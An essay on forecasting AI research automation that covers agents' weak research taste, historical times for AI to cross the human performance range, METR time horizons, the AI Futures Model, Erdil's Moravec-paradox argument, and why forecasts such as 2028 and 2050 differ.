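The best argument that the agents lacked taste is that they kept failing in the same way. Random mistakes should vary between runs, yet all five runs, including two pilots and the one with OpenAI's model, had similar problems. If each run had a 50% chance of avoiding them, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. However, the runs covered two research questions between them and used much the same instructions, so they are weaker evidence than five independent tests.

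After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for longer, but the agents still settled on an approach too soon. They had money and time, and their own reviewer repeatedly rejected their work, yet they spent days revising weak papers instead of looking for a better idea. This looks more like poor judgement about what is worth doing than carelessness, such as forgetting a page limit.

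The AI reviewer is weaker evidence of taste than it first appears, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive. Researchers could test whether it can tell good papers from bad by giving it a mix of unpublished ones. Kirgis's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on their first conclusions.

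A missing skill explains the results somewhat better than random unreliability does, at least for the models in the study. But the results don't suggest that the skill needs a separate mechanism. In Schunn and Anderson's simulated laboratory, many bright undergraduates also ran experiments without testing the theories they were supposed to test, while the professors tested them from the start. Agents may have had little training in when to abandon a project, because published papers rarely record these decisions and a computer can't easily grade them.

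A shadow evaluation could separate the two explanations by having an expert decide only which hypotheses to pursue and when to give up, while the agent did everything else. If the agent then produced publishable papers, its main weakness would have been taste. If it still lost track of its instructions and drew conclusions from tiny experiments, better taste would not be enough.

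## Forecasting how fast AI passes from ordinary to expert ability

Forecasters who expect capable AI researchers within a few years and those who expect them decades from now often start from similar facts about today's systems. They disagree about how far apart ordinary and expert ability are for a machine, and how quickly developers can close that gap. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence, which implies that AI should cross the human range (the distance from a weak or average person to the best people at a task) in hardly any time. In the best-documented games, however, AI took decades to cross that range.

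### How long earlier crossings took

AI Impacts has published short histories of several tasks. These are the dates it gives, with the number of years between them:

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the best human, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
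| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |

Most of the dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph by Moravec, who gave a 1957 program a beginner's rating of about 800 without naming a source. It puts the end date at 2006 rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove a program is the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, which was higher than the human record at the time, Kasparov's 2851, and higher than the record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

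In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had only informed guesses about the early programs. The date when AI finished crossing that range is more certain, because AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers that a 1956 program played at beginner level, partly from a story that IBM's share price rose because the program was shown to shareholders. In 1994, the program Chinook won the world title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with it and then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook was therefore close to the best player but not clearly better.

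*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) doesn't follow AI progress as far as the best players. It ends with a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. According to Scientific American, critics said AlphaStar's matches against professionals were unfair, and Korzekwa notes that the comparison depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

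The record of AI detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, doesn't show how long programs took to pass from ordinary to expert ability, because nobody recorded when one first matched an untrained person. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, reports that the first program, in 1996, caught 88% of cases and raised false alarms on about 17% of healthy images, while the average specialist caught 82% and raised false alarms on 5%. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% of cases and raised false alarms on about 7% of healthy images. Johnson says this improvement took about ten years, although the two dates are twenty years apart.

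### Why games may mislead

AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples, and the ones it knows best, are board games. The best players have studied for tens of thousands of hours, which widens the range of human ability. AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence might behave differently because training affects it less.

Games should be easier for machines than research in one respect. A program can play itself millions of times, and every game has a definite result, while researchers rarely get such clear feedback. So AI could take longer to master research than it took to master chess, even if the range of human ability is narrower in research.

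Programs crossed the range of human ability much faster in the ImageNet contest than in games. In ImageNet, a program names the object in a photograph and gets five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives a median error rate of 19% for five untrained people and a rate of 5.1% for one person who had practised the categories. A program first beat the untrained people in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and another beat the practised person in 2015, with 4.5%. That took only three years, but programs had needed at least 14 years to reach the untrained level. The human range may also look narrow because hardly anybody practises naming photographs, so we don't know how good a champion would be.

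### Crossings since 2024

Recent progress looks much faster than earlier progress in games. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% in 2024 to nearly complete success on a harder set of problems less than two years later. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September with the same setup.

However, neither rise covers the full range from ordinary to expert ability. Most people would score about zero on FrontierMath, so a model that scores 2% has already passed ordinary ability. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from members of the public, so a model that matches it has reached only ordinary ability at these games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to collect data on how long AI took to cross this range, also found gaps, because for some tasks people had compared programs only with experts.

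The choice of test also makes progress look abrupt. According to Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, a benchmark can only distinguish models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and models now pass through this middle range quickly. If a test's problems are similarly difficult, scores can rise from almost 0% to almost 100% while the underlying ability improves steadily.

Still, some of the acceleration seems real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. This might be because developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions, although there were also too few early results to be sure.

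A shorter crossing doesn't have to mean that the human range is narrower for today's models than it was for chess programs. Suppose that getting from ordinary to expert ability takes 100 times as much computing power. If developers increase computing power by half every year, they will need

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.5}\approx 11.4$$

years, but if they quadruple it every year, they will need only 3.3. The growth rates are invented, but they show why crossing times in years are hard to carry over from one period to another. The distance is the same in both cases, and only the spending differs.

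### A project of twenty steps

Research also differs from a single game or photograph because one bad step can ruin a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and all of them have to succeed. The chance that the project succeeds is then $p^{20}$:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

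An AI system whose success rate at every step of a project rose from 90% to 99% would go from failing at most projects to completing most of them. We would expect a jump like this if research and ordinary thinking share their mechanisms, because whatever makes one step more reliable should help with the others.

The same jump can come from a single step. Suppose the system already succeeds at 19 steps 99% of the time but at the remaining one, say choosing a promising hypothesis, only 5% of the time. The project succeeds with probability

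$$0.99^{19}\times0.05\approx4\%$$

and raising the weak step to 99% lifts the total to 82%.

The two cases give different amounts of warning. In the first, the system's failure rate on two-step everyday tasks would fall from about one in five to one in fifty as its research improved. In the second, everyday tasks that don't need the weak step would go well both before and after the jump, so only a test of the weak step itself could show that the jump was coming.

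The second case doesn't require a separate mechanism, because an unlearned skill would have the same effect. The agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues fit this case fairly well, because they could do the engineering but chose poor experiments.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently. In practice, failures probably cluster, because some projects are harder than others. If every step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all projects and 81% of the time in the other half, the average is still 90%, but about 42% of projects succeed instead of 12%. Nearly all of the successful projects are easy ones.

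Correcting mistakes changes the results even more. Suppose the system notices 80% of its failed steps and tries each of those once more. A step that used to succeed 90% of the time now succeeds

$$0.9+0.1\times0.8\times0.9=97.2\%$$

of the time, and the project's chance rises from 12% to 57%. The same habit does much less for the project with one very weak step, which goes from 4% to about 8%, because a second attempt at that step will probably fail too.

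More attempts would help with the weak step, but only if the system can tell when it has succeeded. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the system can check the results perfectly, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success 64% of the time. Perfect checking is possible for a proof in Lean, where a computer checks each attempt. Checking a choice of hypothesis is much harder, because each attempt may take months of experiments and it can be hard to tell a bad choice from bad luck.

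### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures something close to this kind of reliability. It gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length that it completes 80% of the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since a model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

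The difference between the two horizons matters a great deal for research. Suppose every hour of human work brings the same risk of a fatal mistake, so a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ hours completes a task of $t$ hours with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

If $h$ is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is about five hours and the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. The AI would complete a project that takes a person 160 hours, or about a month, roughly once in a thousand attempts. METR fits a different S-shaped curve to its results, so these aren't its figures, but they show why an AI with a horizon of two working days would still be far from reliable on a month-long project.

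METR's estimates have risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute has since put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at just over four months. If the 50% horizon also doubled every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 160 in

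$$4\times\log_2 10\approx13$$

months.

Nobody can currently check forecasts of how fast AI will reach expert ability properly. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete, but it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure gives little information about the best models. Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

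Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts depend heavily on time horizons, lists further problems in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The people who set the times for long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who set them for short ones. METR's curve-fitting method can occasionally give a model a shorter horizon when it gets better at some tasks. Kokotajlo also doesn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an AI to replace programmers, or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years.

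A long horizon is also only partial evidence of research ability, because METR chooses the tasks, which leaves out much of research taste.

### Treating coding and research taste separately

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models coding and research taste as separate abilities. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would keep over its entire staff of human programmers if it had to choose. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all the company's human researchers obsolete.

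The model makes the first forecast by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusting it for changes in computing power and staff and for the help that AI already gives its developers. An automated coder alone can speed up research only so much, because the company still has limited computing power for experiments. Better research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gets more out of each one, so the time between the two milestones depends largely on how quickly AI improves at this skill.

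To give taste a number, the model sets the value that a median researcher gets from an experiment at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7. A researcher $z$ standard deviations above the median then gets

$$3.7^{z/3.1}$$

so each standard deviation adds about 53%. The model puts AI on the same scale. Whenever an AI company's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grows tenfold, the AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations.

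In the model, AI replaces only the researchers it outperforms. Steady progress in the AI's taste therefore has little effect on a company's research at first, when the AI is better than only the weakest researchers, and a much larger effect once everyone relies on its judgement. This is another way a smooth improvement can look like a jump from the outside.

The evidence for the conversion is thin. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI had crossed the human range on other measures. But crossing that range took 49 years in chess and three on ImageNet, and neither tests taste. A survey with 12 responses supports the assumption that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of research by about the same amount, at least among human researchers. Nobody knows whether this holds for an AI far above the human range. The formula implies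 that, at nine standard deviations above the median, each experiment would be worth about 45 times as much as a median researcher's.

A better estimate would need direct measurements of research taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an attempt to test whether models can predict which research approaches will pay off before anyone tries them. The test ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations, which is convenient, but a paper on a fashionable topic can do so even if its experiments were badly chosen.

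The AI Futures Project models the two abilities separately, but both improve with the same effective compute, and the forecasters assume that if one improves quickly, the other probably will too. This is closer to a common cause with different delays than to separate mechanisms. In an earlier model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, some of the same forecasters expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, although their definition required only coding ability.

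METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering. Combining them loses little if they are two ends of a single range, from small tasks to large ones, but the model could predict full automation too early if taste is a bottleneck that improves at its own pace.

The dates also depend on assumptions that have nothing to do with taste. The AI Futures Project usually assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

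$$\frac{4}{1-0.9}=40$$

months, after which the model could handle tasks of any length. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon after 40 months has grown about a thousandfold, which is enormous but finite. METR found that changing this one assumption could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Changes in method have moved the forecasts as much as new evidence has. With typical settings, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the AI Futures Model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the difference came from assuming that developers would get less help from AI along the way, partly because the forecasters found a mistake in the older model. Three months after publishing the new model, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*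 (2026). A later update shortened the project's timelines only slightly.

### Erdil's argument from variation

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) doesn't expect research to be especially hard to automate. He tries to turn Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, into a rule for predicting which jobs AI will automate first.

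He first argues that genes can't encode a brain's detailed knowledge. He estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution can therefore only have shaped how the brain learns. Like Moravec, he thinks it has equipped the brain much better to learn vision and movement than mathematics or science.

Erdil then argues that people differ little in abilities that evolution has optimised heavily. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but he thinks some mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. If so, a wide gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training, suggests that evolution has optimised the ability little and that it should be relatively easy for AI to match. He therefore expects early automation of the abstract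 reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, and late automation of plumbing, surgery and car repair.

The weakest step is treating variation between people as a measure of optimisation. Harmful mutations can make people differ in an ability whether it is easy or hard to improve, and Shockley's model shows that output can vary far more than ability does. Erdil accepts that the rule doesn't always work and treats it as one signal among many.

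Others reject the paradox altogether. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks it reflects the values of people who build AI more than it reflects facts. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, would weaken the pattern, but a list of striking examples can easily omit them.

AI has solved open problems in mathematics while household robots remain limited, which fits Erdil's prediction so far. But computers' ability to check proofs explains the success in mathematics just as well, without reference to evolution. Research whose results can't be checked exactly is a better test of his argument, and the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study are weak evidence against it.

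Erdil's argument and the AI Futures Model could both be right, because Erdil compares research with other occupations, while the model compares two parts of research with each other. They would both hold if AI learned to code first, then to choose experiments well, and then to fix a car. It is unclear whether the "abstract reasoning" that Erdil expects AI to automate early includes research taste. A later discussion with him, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, lists agency and common sense among the skills that are still difficult for AI. If open-ended research depends on those skills, automating it may first require progress in ordinary abilities.

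### Why one forecast is 2028 and another is 2050

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The 22 years between these dates look like a huge disagreement about the pace of AI, but the dates refer to different achievements:

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
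| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An AI that replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| METR | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The institute's standard is much broader than OpenAI's. An AI could run all of OpenAI's experiments and still be worse than a very good judge, therapist or primary school teacher. OpenAI's date is also a target, which a company may set to motivate its staff or attract investors, whereas a median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened.

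Even the date of 2050 needs a qualification. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reports that the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The panelists gave 2050 on the condition that this happened. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

$$0.8\times0.5=40\%$$

and a median without the condition would be later.

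The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Project reports that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the second date shouldn't be 69 years after the first. The respondents seem to have imagined different things when they read about tasks and about jobs.

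Disagreements about pace are easier to see when forecasters share a definition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had worked with the same model and defined the automated coder the same way, but Kokotajlo's median for reaching that milestone was late 2029, while Lifland gave mid-2032. Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of suitable training data.

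The institute's panelists probably disagree with OpenAI about pace as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at leading AI companies, so it isn't just a panel of sceptics. The superforecasters, whom the institute includes for their record of accurate predictions, gave a similar median of 2047. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

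The quickest way to separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about the pace of AI progress would be to ask the panel when an AI will be able to do the work of OpenAI's researchers. If the median answer were 2030, definitions would explain most of the gap, and if it were 2045, pace would.

The panel could also say how long it expects AI to take to master other work once AI research is automated. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from automated coding to far surpassing the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks within three years. Someone who agrees with him would find it hard to accept both 2028 for an automated researcher and 2050 for AGI. Both dates could be right if other occupations depend on private data or slow practical experience.
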